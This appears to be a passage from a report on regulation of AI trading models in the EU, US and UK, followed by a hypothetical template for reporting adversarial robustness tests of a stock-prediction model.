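Article 15 doesn't currently apply to ordinary trading models, because they aren't classed as high-risk. High-risk financial uses include credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, according to William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services*. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page excludes systems that decide whether to lend clients money for leveraged trading, and Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Commission's May guidelines don't count stock trading as an essential service. ESMA notes that the high-risk list is subject to annual review. Even for credit scoring, the duties don't apply until 2 December 2027 under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

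In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued guidance for US banks that replaced guidance from 2011. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and isn't enforceable, although supervisors can act against unsafe practices. It recommends testing models on later data, checking the quality of inputs, validating a model before its first use and monitoring it afterwards, but it doesn't mention adversarial tests.

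The revised interagency guidance on model risk management covers AI models except generative and agentic ones. A bank's small convolutional chart network would be covered, but a vision-language model that writes its forecast as text probably wouldn't. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including those the guidance excludes.

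In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets out model-risk principles for them in *SS1/23* (2023). In *PS6/23* (2023), it limits the principles to firms approved to use internal models for regulatory purposes, but says it expects every firm to manage its model risk. The regulator discussed AI with 21 firms in October 2025, and the slides, the Bank of England's *MRM AI and ML Governance Review 2025* (2025), include the question of whether frameworks under SS1/23 are sufficient for the risks. A table of UK positions by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists no new AI-specific rules from the PRA or the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), with FCA guidance indicated for the end of 2026.

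### What a test before release should report

For now, a firm mostly has to decide for itself how to test a trading model against crafted inputs. The test report should contain enough detail for someone else to estimate the possible loss. The entries below are for a hypothetical model that predicts whether each of 40 shares will rise or fall the next day and bets $10,000 on each prediction.

| What to report | Example |
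|---|---|
| Data split | trained on 2012–2021, tuned on 2022–2023, tested on all 250 trading days of 2025, with no filter that uses later prices |
| Skill without an attack | 10,000 predictions, 53.1% correct (always "up": 52.0%), MCC 0.06 |
| Place of the change | data feed, before rescaling and drawing; all altered bars are valid |
| Budget | 0.05% of price in whole ticks, or about 1% of a typical window's range |
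| Attacker's knowledge | input format, defences and public price history, but not the weights or later prices |
| "Down" outputs changed to "up" | 1,440 of 4,800 (30%) |
| "Up" outputs changed to "down" | 520 of 5,200 (10%) |
| Outputs changed by random changes of the same size | 300 of 10,000 (3%) |
| Profit after costs | $42,400 with no attack, $36,900 with random changes, $6,200 under attack |

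A second run with an attacker who knows the weights would show how much the result depends on keeping them secret. For a pattern classifier, the report should also include how many altered charts were still classified correctly and which classes the network assigned to the rest.

The 10,000 predictions cover only 250 days, and shares tend to move together, so the profit of $42,400 is quite uncertain. The differences between the three profits are more reliable because all three come from the same days.

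The profit figures are based on an assumed average gain of $150 per correct bet, an average loss of $150 per wrong one and a cost of $5 per trade. With no attack, the model makes 616 more correct bets than wrong ones, which earns $92,400 before $50,000 in costs. The attack changes about a fifth of the outputs. If those outputs were as accurate as the rest before the attack, earnings before costs would fall to about $56,200. Costs would stay at $50,000, so profit would fall by 85 per cent.
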